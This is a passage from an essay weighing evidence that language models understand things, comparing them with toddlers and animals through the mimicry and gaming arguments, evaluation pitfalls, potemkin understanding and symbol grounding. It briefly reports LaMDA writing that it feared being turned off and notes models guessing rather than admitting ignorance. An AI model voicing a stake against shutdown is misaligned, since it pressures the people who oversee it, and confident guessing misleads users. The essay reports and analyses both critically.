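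The model may still understand something about orbits. Johannes Kepler predicted the motions of the planets with great accuracy decades before Newton explained them, and he is generally credited with some understanding of them. But Kepler had also found a general rule, that every planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and he could state it. The orbit model is as accurate as Kepler was, but there is no sign that it found a comparable rule. Its success shows why a high score on one task, even a nearly perfect one, is weak evidence of how deeply a system understands the subject.

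### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz propose a way to describe such differences. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers according to what a system connects. From lowest to highest, these are conceptual understanding, state-of-the-world understanding and principled understanding. For each tier, they look for a mechanism inside language models that could produce it.

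A system has conceptual understanding if it connects the different ways one thing can appear. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the model was reading about it in English or another language or looking at a picture of it. The pattern was at its strongest only for that bridge. When the researchers set the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers still argue about how reliably their tools identify such patterns, but the effect of changing this one is hard to dismiss.

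State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, for example that the bridge is in San Francisco or that Michael Jordan played basketball. During training, a model stores such facts in the strengths of the connections between its parts. The Othello model also updated its record of the board with every move.

At the highest tier, a system finds a principle that unifies many facts. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers "modulo 113". This works like adding hours on a clock, except that the numbers start again at 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. At first the network memorised its examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the new ones right.

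Nanda and colleagues worked out how. The network treats each number as a rotation around a circle, and adds two numbers by combining their rotations, using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

Here a and b are the numbers to be added, and w determines how far around the circle each step goes. The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. On a single circle, 12 and 14 would score almost as well as 13, so the network adds up the scores from five circles with different values of w, and only the correct answer scores high on all five. Nobody had given the network this method or specified which number each input stood for.

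The network's scores on new examples rose abruptly, but the method had formed gradually before that, while the network was still relying on memorised answers. So even in a system this simple, we can't tell from a sudden improvement when understanding began. Wittgenstein's teacher would have had the same trouble telling when a pupil began to read, even if the pupil's reading suddenly became fluent.

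This is the clearest evidence Beckmann and Queloz discuss of a principle inside a network, but it comes from a tiny network that did only one task. Large language models are messier. To add 36 and 59, one version of Claude combined a rough estimate of the total, about 92, with separate calculations of the last digit. Beckmann and Queloz describe such a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some of which embody real principles while others are shortcuts or memorised text. Researchers found one mechanism that correctly followed the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that responded to whether the statements sounded plausible could overwhelm it. People have this weakness too, though Beckmann and Queloz think they are better at overriding their shortcuts and looking for a few principles that explain many things.

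They also distinguish having a principle from finding a new one when needed. The network that adds on a circle learned its method during training and can't learn another without more training. In 2025, they thought language models had more difficulty than people with puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. If that was a limit on what such models could discover, the leading models have since moved well beyond it in at least some fields.

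### Strong but uneven

By late 2026 the leading models could prove theorems that had been open problems and solve expert-level physics problems. They can't have copied those proofs from their training text, because nobody had written them before.

The leading models are much less alike in how they deal with questions they can't answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know a fact. In its results from October and November 2026, some leading models guessed far more often than others. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows more, since a model that never answered anything would score zero. Solving hard problems and recognising one's own ignorance are evidently separate abilities in these systems, as Ackerman's game also suggests.

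These systems are limited mainly by being uneven rather than weak, and this affects how we can compare them with toddlers and dogs. Children acquire many abilities in a fairly regular order. If a girl can give a puppet six toys when it asks for six, we can be confident that she can also give it two. With a language model, success at a hard task is a much poorer guide to whether it can do an easy one. It is therefore misleading to say that a model has the understanding of a six-year-old. GPT-4 matched six-year-olds on one set of stories in 2023, but it could answer far more chemistry questions than they can, and it had no experience of everyday tasks such as finding a lost shoe.

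Premise 3 of the argument has to be assessed one ability at a time. The best models of 2026 do at least as well as young children at keeping track of what people believe in written stories and games. The direct comparison for finding food in unfamiliar surroundings is between children and the Animal-AI programs of 2020, and the children mostly did better. Whether a model detects gaps in its own knowledge depends on the model, and sometimes on whether it can write out its reasoning first.

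People who first compared chatbots with toddlers often argued that a machine might understand a little even though it made childish mistakes. That defence is no longer needed for mathematics, where the leading models now do things that almost no adult can. A critic is more likely to be suspicious of a system that can do so much and still fails at something simple. Descartes took the same unevenness in animals as evidence that they lack reason. Someone who thinks that a dog understands where its food is has rejected that inference for dogs, and needs a further reason to accept it for machines.

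## Whether the same behaviour is the same evidence in an AI system

One possible further reason is how language models get their abilities. They learn from text by people who mostly understood what they were writing about, so they may reproduce the signs of understanding without having any. A good answer from a chatbot would then be weaker evidence of understanding than the same answer from a child. Defenders of the models reply that the comparison can also be unfair to machines, because a machine can fail a test designed for people for reasons unrelated to understanding.

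### The mimicry argument

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, develop the worry about imitation in detail. Their examples of mimicry include the viceroy butterfly, which resembles the monarch. Monarchs are toxic, and predators learn to avoid them. On the standard account, viceroys evolved similar wings because predators mistake them for monarchs. A monarch's w pattern is good evidence that it is toxic, but a viceroy's is not, because we can explain the viceroy's pattern by how predators react to it, without assuming that the viceroy is toxic.

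Schwitzgebel and Pober call something a mimic when this sort of explanation fits it. A mimic has a visible feature because that feature resembles one that observers treat as a sign of something hidden. A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on is a simple case. People who say "hello" usually intend to greet someone, but the toy makes the sound because its designer knew how children would hear it, so nobody infers that the toy intends anything. The argument about AI then runs as follows:

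1. If something is a mimic, its visible feature is not normally enough reason to infer the hidden one.
2. Many AI systems mimic features that are signs of consciousness in people.
3. So we cannot infer that these systems are conscious from features that would show it in people.

The second step depends on how developers first train language models. Early training rewards a model only for matching human text. The model's answers would therefore change if people had written different things about the same world, but not if the world had been different and the text the same. Schwitzgebel and Pober apply this to knowledge as well as consciousness. We can infer that a person who says Sacramento is the capital of California knows it, but they think we need a further argument to infer the same about ChatGPT when it produces that sentence.

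They conclude only that the behaviour no longer supports the inference that chatbots are conscious. They don't conclude that chatbots lack consciousness, since a mimic may also have the hidden feature, just as a viceroy butterfly might turn out to be toxic to some predators.

Schwitzgebel and Pober use this argument against a principle closely related to the argument from consistency, that we should judge aliens and robots by the same tests. If an alien steps out of a spaceship and greets us, they think we should presume that it is conscious, because it would be a strange piece of luck if humans were among the few sophisticated creatures in the universe that were conscious. They would not presume this about a robot designed to imitate us, even if its behaviour were just as sophisticated as the alien's.

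*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) defends the opposite view, arguing that if a machine behaved exactly like a person, even in close and responsive conversation, anyone who treated the two differently would have to rely on metaphysical commitments, because no behaviour would separate them. But a system's history is ordinary evidence, and using it requires no metaphysics. A teacher who receives two perfect exam papers and then learns that one pupil had the answer key has good reason to trust that pupil's paper less.

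### The gaming problem

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch raised a similar worry about sentience in an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, which YFile (2023) reproduces. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, came to believe that the company's language model LaMDA could feel after it wrote that it was deeply afraid of being turned off. If a person said this, it would be evidence of fear. But LaMDA's training text contained many descriptions of fear that people find believable, and its developers had built it to write what a person might write. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem. A system can game a criterion without intending to deceive anyone. It does so when it uses human data to produce behaviour that satisfies the criterion, whether or not it has what the criterion is supposed to detect.

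The problem also arises with facial expressions. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that grimaces when a trainee doctor presses too hard. It registers the pressure and produces the expression a person would typically make, so its grimace is no evidence that it feels pain.

Andrews and Birch think animals are different from AI systems. Scientists look for signs of pain such as nursing a wound, or giving up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus if it is severe enough. An octopus that does these things hasn't learned from human writing which behaviour people find convincing, so the best explanation is that it feels pain. Birch makes the same contrast in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, saying that nobody studying a mouse has to worry whether the mouse knows what persuades humans.

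Animals and AI systems do differ here, but Andrews and Birch overstate the difference when they write that there is no reason to worry about gaming in animals. The horse Clever Hans learned from people's reactions when to stop tapping, and so gave answers they found convincing. Schwitzgebel and Pober mention that a parrot's imitation of human speech may serve to win its owner's affection. To some degree, such influences also affect a dog that has lived with a family for ten years, though not an octopus in the sea.

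### From consciousness to understanding

Both arguments are mainly about consciousness, and they need two additions before they count against an AI system's understanding. The first is the premise that a system can easily produce the signs of understanding without understanding anything. The same premise about pain is obviously true, since an actor can scream convincingly while feeling fine. Understanding is harder to fake for long. Someone might pretend to understand addition by memorising a table of sums, but if he also gets the right answer for numbers that aren't in any table, it would be strange to say he is pretending. So the premise is plausible when a system names the capital of California, which it can copy from thousands of pages, but much less plausible when it solves a problem that nobody has written about.

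Searle would disagree, because the man in the Chinese room can answer new questions without understanding Chinese. But his argument is different from the mimicry argument, because it applies to any program, including one that has never used human text.

Imitation must also be the best explanation of what the system does. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that this has become less true. After early training, developers can also reward a model for correct answers and for actions that achieve a goal, and some models can use tools such as calculators. Schwitzgebel and Pober therefore don't regard such models as pure mimics, though they think imitation is still the main reason that models produce sentences we can interpret. They are probably right about the sentences, but imitation is a poor explanation of why a model gets a calculation right after developers have rewarded it for thousands of correct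 ones.

### How training on human text weakens the evidence

We can put this more exactly with the likelihood comparison, which measures how much more probable a behaviour is with understanding than without it. Suppose an examiner asks why the moon has phases. The numbers are again made up for illustration.

| What happens | Probability with understanding | Probability without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
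| A pupil who has never come across an explanation gives a good one | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 |
| A language model that has trained on thousands of explanations gives a good one | 0.9 | 0.8 | about 1.1 |
| The same model works out the phases of two moons around an invented planet | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 |

If we started with a 50% probability that each understood, the good explanation would raise it to about 99% for the pupil but only 53% for the model. The evidence is weaker for the model because training gives a system that doesn't understand another way to succeed, without changing how likely it is to succeed if it does understand.

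Andrews and Birch write that a marker loses its evidential value once a system can game it. That is strictly true only if the two probabilities are equal. They may be nearly equal for statements about feelings, because almost any fluent system will write something believable. They usually differ a little for factual questions and can differ a lot for unfamiliar problems. If the model in the table also solved the problem about the invented planet, the probability that it understood would rise from 53% to about 89%, provided that only understanding connected the two successes.

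### Ways to restore the evidence

Schwitzgebel and Pober themselves point out that the more demanding the observer, the more likely it is that a mimic must acquire the hidden feature to satisfy them. For example, the obvious way to behave for years as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. Most people are not very demanding observers of chatbots, but in mathematics the observer can be a program that checks every step of a proof and rejects text that merely sounds like a mathematician's. When the leading models prove theorems that nobody had proved before, a critic can still say that they do it without understanding, but imitation of existing proofs is not enough to explain their success.

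Changing a familiar test has a similar effect. Kosinski's revised false-belief tasks, for instance, showed that GPT-3-davinci-003's original success was much weaker evidence than GPT-4's. But changed tests don't stay new, because any published set of altered stories will soon become training text for language models. Andrews and Birch make the same point about their own essay.

Evidence from inside a system is harder to game than its behaviour. Andrews and Birch hope to find internal markers of sentience, but they think no current theory of consciousness can show us which features to look for. People who study understanding often have a better idea of what to look for. The researchers who examined the Othello model, for example, knew they were looking for a record of the board.

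Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that most of what children say is not mimicry in their sense, even if children learn by imitation too. When a child repeats "blicket" after an adult says it beside an unfamiliar object, they think she does so because she understands that the word refers to the object. They say much the same about Alex, a parrot who said "four corner paper" when a square piece of paper was in front of him.

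That is a good description of a toddler who names what she sees, but children also show signs of understanding before they understand. Many two-year-olds can recite number words whose meanings they don't know, and a schoolchild may memorise a definition only because it will satisfy her teacher, which makes her a mimic by Schwitzgebel and Pober's definition. Psychologists and teachers check for understanding by asking a child for four toys, or setting a problem that wasn't in the textbook, rather than dismissing everything children say. Researchers can test language models in the same way, though problems that weren't in the training data are harder to find because that data is so much larger than a textbook.

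### When a failure is weak evidence

A failure counts against an ability only if it is more probable without the ability than with it, so anything else that makes a capable system fail weakens the evidence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, complain that researchers who apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models readily say that a model passed a test without having the ability, but rarely that it failed despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that a failure always means the ability is missing "auxiliary oversight".

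Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested for such effects using ideas from child psychology. Researchers can test whether a model recognises good grammar by showing it two sentences and asking for the number of the better one, or by comparing the probabilities it gives to sentences like "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The second method doesn't require the model to interpret a question about grammar, which is a separate skill. Children, too, can tell when a sentence is well formed long before they can explain the rule.

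Hu and Frank made a similar comparison with puzzles. In one, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer is that the coat costs $3, but it actually costs $1.50. With the harder method, a model had to write the answer itself, while with the easier one it only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Models scored lower with the more demanding methods on these puzzles and on tests of reasoning by analogy, word prediction and grammar. The difference was greatest for smaller models and those with less training, much as the demands of a test affect younger children most.

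The easier method doesn't always measure what we care about. If a model gives $1.50 a slightly higher probability than $3 but would never write either, it has at best a very faint grasp of the puzzle. But a faint grasp is still partial understanding, and a test that required a written answer would miss it.

People and machines may also receive different amounts of help. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had received none of this. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had seen.

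Some limits come from how a model processes text. Language models usually handle text in chunks called tokens, which can be single letters, whole words or common numbers such as 100. This makes adding long numbers harder, because the tokens may not line up with the digits that need adding. Voudouris and colleagues report that models do much better at arithmetic when researchers reduce this mismatch.

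A model's answer also depends on how much computation it can do first. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to fill a gap in a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars to make lamps. The writer had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of internal processing the model favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks". Millière and Rathkopf compare such cases to a student who can't solve a problem in her head but solves it immediately with pen and paper.

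### The dispute over altered alphabets

It is not always clear whether a task's demand is separate from the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models could match or beat the average person at puzzles about strings of letters. For instance, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Lewis and Mitchell found that models scored lower on similar puzzles with the alphabet in a different order, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy.

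Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles require counting positions in the new alphabet, which language models did badly unless they could run a program to help. The models may have worked out the analogy and then miscounted. Suppose that people who can reason by analogy fail an altered puzzle 20% of the time, and people without that ability fail 95% of the time. A failure is then almost five times as probable without the ability. If a model with the ability would still fail 80% of the time because it counts badly, and a model without it would fail 95% of the time, a failure is only about 1.2 times as probable without the ability, so it is very weak evidence that the model can't reason by analogy.

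But a defender can't just assume the 80%, any more than a researcher can blame every failure by a chimpanzee on the test. The reply from Webb and colleagues does predict that models should do well on altered alphabets once they can count reliably. A critic might respond that keeping one's place in an unfamiliar sequence is part of flexible reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf would settle this by asking whether the failure comes from the same parts of the model as its successes. In many cases, nobody yet knows enough about the inside of a large model to say.

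### Unfamiliar methods and idealised humans

A model may also pass every test but work in a way that no human does. Millière and Rathkopf call it mechanistic chauvinism to conclude from this difference alone that the model lacks the ability. The small network that adds numbers by combining rotations, for example, uses a method that no child uses, but it gives the right answer for numbers it wasn't trained on. A vast table of memorised sums would be different, because it couldn't answer any sum it didn't contain.

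Millière and Rathkopf accept that we have to begin with human abilities, since we know those best, but they object to including human mechanisms in the definition of an ability. If adding meant adding with nerve cells, computers would by definition be unable to add, and no experiment could show otherwise.

It is not chauvinism to point out that an AI system's method differs from ours when the difference predicts failures. Voudouris and colleagues describe image-recognition networks that sometimes name objects more accurately than people, but whose accuracy collapses after changes to the images too slight for a person to notice. This happens because the networks mostly rely on superficial features such as textures.

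Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that critics often judge non-humans against an inflated idea of human ability, which he calls anthropofabulation. Critics say, for example, that neural networks need far more data than people. One standard training set contains 14 million images. The program AlphaGo played over 100 million games of Go against versions of itself, whereas its human opponent, Lee Sedol, can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. People also seem to learn some new categories from a single example.

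Buckner replies that human learning involves more examples than common sense supposes. This seems right at least for a toddler who learns "giraffe" from one picture, since she has already spent thousands of hours looking at things from different angles. Buckner also argues that human decisions are hard to interpret, and that people are notorious for finding ways to earn a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. He leaves language aside, but his argument also applies to some criticism of chatbots. When Strachan and colleagues gave people the altered false-belief stories, which had seemed trivially easy, people did badly on half of the alterations.

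### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis and colleagues offer a more precise reason for distrusting a machine's successes. They give a mathematical form to their argument that exams work on people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that gives each possible example x the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that, for every interpretation f that a human might have,

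if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation. A machine might have an interpretation that no human would have, and so answer all these questions correctly but be wrong about other examples. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

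They conclude that human exams are valid for language models only if the models misunderstand things as humans do. That condition is stricter than necessary. If a model had misunderstandings that no human has, but each one led to a wrong answer somewhere on the exam, the exam would still be valid. Its validity depends on whether models actually pass it and then fail elsewhere.

The researchers chose concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and used a correct definition as the keystone. A model that had defined a concept correctly then had to classify examples by whether they fitted it, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The examples came partly from recent poetry competitions, economics doctoral students and Reddit posts in which people ask whether they are overreacting.

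The models failed to produce a proper example about 40% of the time, and they also failed 40% of the editing tasks. They misjudged examples about 28% of the time, but the reported rate is 55% because the researchers doubled it so that 100% would equal guessing, which is wrong half the time. Performance varied a good deal between models. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to produce a proper example 23% of the time, and Qwen2-VL failed 62% of the time.

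Defining a concept may seem too easy a test of understanding, since a pupil can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis, counting only cases in which a model had both defined the concept and judged several examples correctly. In these cases, the model was only modestly more likely to get ten further questions right.

Another test measured how often models contradicted themselves. Each model wrote an intended example or non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time.

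In another test, the models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had got right, and then marked their own answers. Claude, for example, wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked that answer as wrong. The researchers also asked the models for some slightly wrong answers, so that a model couldn't do well by approving everything. On average, the marking differed from what it should have been about 31% of the time. O3-mini did slightly worse than average at marking, even though it had been consistent about its own examples.

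The study is good evidence that a correct definition was a weaker sign of understanding in these models than it usually is in a person. How much weaker is uncertain, because no group of people took the tests. The researchers looked at some of the failures and judged that a person who understood the concept would not make them. That judgement is convincing when a model offers two words that don't rhyme as a rhyme, but less so when it misjudges whether a Reddit post shows a particular bias. People trained in logic can state the rules for "if" and still turn over the wrong cards in Wason's task. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are not a guide to the leading models of late 2026.

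The definition of potemkin understanding also does not allow for partial understanding, because a single wrong answer about any example is enough to show that f differs from f*. By this standard, the three-year-old who counts to ten and hands over a fistful of blocks does not understand "four", and neither does a child who gets it right most of the time. The models judged about 72% of the examples correctly, which is well above guessing, so someone who accepts the whole study can still say that they partly understand the concepts. But she should not assume that a model which defines a haiku well can do the other things that a person who gave the same definition could do.

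### What a fair comparison requires

Giving a child and a machine the same test does not guarantee a fair comparison. To avoid overestimating the machine, researchers need problems that are unlikely to be in its training text, rewordings that would affect only a system relying on the wording, and a list of other ways it might have succeeded. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research that describes AI behaviour in human terms, recommends writing down two to five such alternatives, including role-play and confusion. It also tells researchers not to use language that implies intent unless they have causal evidence about the system's internal mechanism.

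Nobody demands that sort of evidence before saying a toddler is trying to get a biscuit. The stricter standard makes sense for a chatbot's words, because imitation is a serious alternative explanation, but less sense for a program that has learned to find food in a simulated arena without using human text. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that their argument would not apply to models trained mainly by interacting directly with the world.

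Researchers should give an AI system the same instructions and practice as people, remove demands unrelated to the ability being tested, and test people on the same questions instead of guessing how they would do. Otherwise they may underestimate the system. If the system fails and its defenders want to change the test, they should first say what result would persuade them that it lacks the ability.

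These precautions can conflict. Worked examples may remove an unfair handicap, but they also give a language model something to copy. Researchers can reduce this problem by making the test questions harder than the examples in a relevant way, such as by adding more nested clauses. A model that has understood the task should then do much better than one that has only copied the pattern.

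## Whether understanding requires a living body or goals of one's own

Even if a machine passes tests designed with every precaution, a critic can say that it lacks something necessary for understanding. Its results would then not show that it understands, just as driving well does not make someone a licensed driver. The main candidates for what is missing are a brain, contact with the things that words are about, and goals of one's own. The objection defeats premise 4 only if toddlers and dogs have what the machine lacks and there is some reason to think that understanding requires it.

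### The causal powers of brains

Searle thinks brains produce understanding much as mammary glands produce milk, and that anything else that understands must have causal powers equal to a brain's. A computer simulation of lactation makes no milk, and a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, so he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

Searle allows that things other than brains could understand. Martians might have beliefs even if their heads contained quite different stuff, and people might one day build a thinking machine from artificial nerve cells or with some other chemistry. He treats whether other materials could produce understanding as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll. His view rules out only that something could understand merely because it runs a certain program, so it doesn't strictly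 require a living body.

Some critics asked Searle to imagine a program that copied every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replied by imagining a set of water pipes in place of the computer. Each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse, and a man who knows no Chinese looks up which valves to open, so that good answers in Chinese come out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy only the pattern of the brain's activity, not its power to produce understanding.

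It is hard to say what that power is. A chemist can test whether a new substance photosynthesises by looking for sugar, but we would have to judge whether Martians had the power to understand from what they said and did, because their bodies would be made of different material from ours. If a Martian's behaviour could show that it had the right powers, a machine's could too, unless we already knew that running a program is not enough for understanding. The case against machine understanding therefore rests on the Chinese room argument, and the comparison with milk adds little. It is also unclear whether understanding is like milk, which a simulation can't produce, or like chess, which a computer does play when it simulates a chess player.

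Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, just as a clock is defined by keeping time, whether it uses brass wheels or a quartz crystal. A dog's belief that there is food behind the box is whatever state results from seeing the food put there and makes the dog go to the box when it is hungry. Pelczar goes further in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, arguing that a mind needs only an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's, whatever internal structure supports it. He concludes that we are closer than most people realise to building conscious, intelligent machines. Many functionalists would also require the right internal organisation, since otherwise a gigantic table of sensible replies might count as a mind.

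Searle accuses people who think a program is enough for a mind of dualism, because they treat the mind as independent of the brain. The charge seems unfair. A story has to exist on paper, on a screen or in someone's memory, but we can accept that any of these will do without believing that stories are made of a non-physical substance.

Animals can't show whether understanding requires life, because they are all alive. Besides slime moulds, Voudouris and colleagues mention research on cognition in bacteria and plants, which also have no nerve cells. If any of these organisms has cognition, nerve cells aren't necessary for it, but life might still be. Someone who accepts the Chinese room argument has a reason to deny that a program understands anything. For anyone else, the lack of a brain shows only that a machine's understanding, if it has any, has a different physical basis from ours.

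### The octopus and the coconut

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) quotes his question of how the meaning of symbols could be "intrinsic to the system, rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese would find more symbols in every entry, but never the things the words refer to, such as a horse.

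In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that language models can't avoid this problem, because a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning. In their best-known illustration, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable, and an extremely clever octopus listens in. Although it knows no English, the octopus notices patterns and learns to predict very accurately how one islander will reply to the other. But it has never seen anything on the islands, so if someone put several objects in front of it, it could not tell which was the coconut. If one islander invented a catapult and began to discuss it, Bender and Koller think the octopus would not know what the islander meant.

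Language models have done better than Bender and Koller's octopus, since they can discuss devices that nobody has built. But the octopus heard only two people's conversation, whereas a model's training text includes much about ropes and levers. Bender and Koller could accept the model's success and still deny that its words mean anything to it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a sufficiently capable octopus could form hypotheses about what kind of world would produce such messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They admit there is little direct evidence that language models do this explicitly.

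In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to. We understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine could exist. We also understand "postage stamp", and could recognise stamps made of clear glass, stamps bigger than a house, or scented stamps used by intelligent ants. Nobody who learns the word has considered all these cases. We do know, roughly, that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered.

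On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, such as payment, letter and delivery. Physics provides another example. In the equation

f = m · a,

force, mass and acceleration help to explain one another, and most people who use the equation can say very little about what force or mass ultimately is. If relations like these are the main part of meaning, a text-only model could learn much of it, because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from records of the moon's movements.

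However, relations alone may not be enough. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that different sets of things can stand in the same pattern of relations, so the pattern may not determine which of them a concept is about. For example, a floor plan from a building with four identical floors doesn't show which floor it represents.

One way to fill this gap is to borrow reference from other speakers. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) say they can talk about the Tianzi mountains in China without having been there, because they belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to people who have. They think it absurd to require that speakers can pick out whatever their words refer to. A language model could acquire "Tianzi" much as they did. They also argue that much human thought is "parasitic" in Harnad's sense. Someone who believes that quarks come in three colours could not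 have had that thought without learning the words from physicists.

The best answer is that people who borrow the name of a mountain they have never seen have usually seen other mountains, and people who talk about quarks have handled ordinary objects. Their borrowed words depend on words they learned through their senses, and a text-only model has no words of that kind.

### What blind people know about colour

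People born blind are a useful test case because they learn about colour without seeing it. John Locke described a blind man who thought about colours at length, then announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke took this to show that the man had no idea of scarlet.

Later research suggests that blind people understand much more than this. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared adults born blind with sighted adults. The blind adults were less likely to say that bananas were yellow or stop signs red. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to be the same colour than two cars. They gave similar explanations for this and made similar predictions about objects the researchers had invented. The blind adults sometimes lacked a fact that sighted four-year-olds know, but they understood why some kinds of things have a typical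 colour and others don't.

A blind child can also give a visual word her own meaning. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a girl called Kelli, who was blind almost from birth. When someone told her to "look up", she raised her hands and kept her head still. Blindfolded sighted children of a similar age tilted their heads. For Kelli, looking meant exploring with her hands, so she clearly understood the word, though differently from a sighted child.

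Language models also learn some of the structure of colour from text. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 the names of colours with their RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue light a screen produces. Goldstein and Levinstein report that after seeing examples only of reds, GPT-3 could work out codes for blues. GPT-3 might have remembered the codes from its training text, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole range of colours, which changed the codes but kept the relations between colours the same. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that text-only models' representations of colour words partly match people's judgements of how similar colours are.

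Blind adults who have never seen colour can still understand it well. So the fact that a model has never seen colour isn't enough reason to deny that it understands anything about it. But blind people can touch, hear and smell, and they learned to talk while doing things with other people. A text-only model has no direct experience of anything, so the comparison doesn't show that something could understand the world without any senses.

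Such a system would also find it harder to discover its mistakes. A dog that sees a plastic bone can sniff it and find out that it isn't real. Cappelen and Dever reply that a model can check one report against another, which is how historians learn about ancient Rome. That works as long as the reports don't all share the same error.

*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a text-only model could understand language in a non-trivial sense. However, many models now also train on images, and some control robots. Goldstein and Levinstein describe models that represent a picture of a cat and the word "cat" in a shared system. They also describe Google's PaLM-E, which can use a robot arm to find a bag of chips on a counter and pick it up. They call the grounding objection fragile because it may not apply to models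 like these, even if it succeeds against text-only models.

Searle argues that adding a camera would not produce understanding. He imagines himself inside a robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from a television camera and some that he hands back move the robot's legs. He doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before. The force of the octopus objection to chatbots therefore depends on whether the people who make it would still object if the octopus could see the islands. If they would not, their objection applies to text-only models and becomes weaker as models learn more from images and action. If they would, they are relying on Searle's argument, and the octopus's isolation doesn't matter.

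Piantadosi and Hill agree that perception and action would give a machine a richer and more human understanding of language. They compare this to the discovery that water is H₂O, which enriched a concept that already had meaning. Similarly, most of what a text-only model lacks seems to make its understanding less rich without ruling it out. Its understanding of coconuts would be shallow in some ways and different from a child's, but it could still be partial understanding.

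### Whether a machine has to care

In a 1979 discussion of whether computers could understand ordinary language, the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He thought many stories make sense only to a reader who knows what it is to have something at stake. He argued that only a being that cares about who it is can care about guilt, self-respect or death, and that only such a being can really read.

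This view is partly right. Someone who had never minded losing anything might predict what a grieving character would do but miss the point of the story. Caring also makes mistakes matter to whoever makes them. A dog that goes to the wrong box misses its dinner, but it is not obvious that naming the wrong box is bad for a chatbot.

Haugeland's condition is too demanding as a general requirement for partial understanding. A three-year-old has at most a faint idea of herself as someone with a life to lead, and a dog presumably has none, yet both understand where their food is. The condition is more plausible for understanding novels than for understanding where food is hidden. People can also understand a subject without caring about it. A bored teenager, for example, may understand fractions well.

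A critic could make the weaker claim that a creature must care about something in order to understand anything. Children and animals all meet this condition, so they can't show whether it is necessary. Every animal that understands anything also wants things, probably because a brain that didn't help it get food or avoid danger would have wasted a lot of energy. Wanting things may be part of what understanding is, or it may only explain why understanding evolved.

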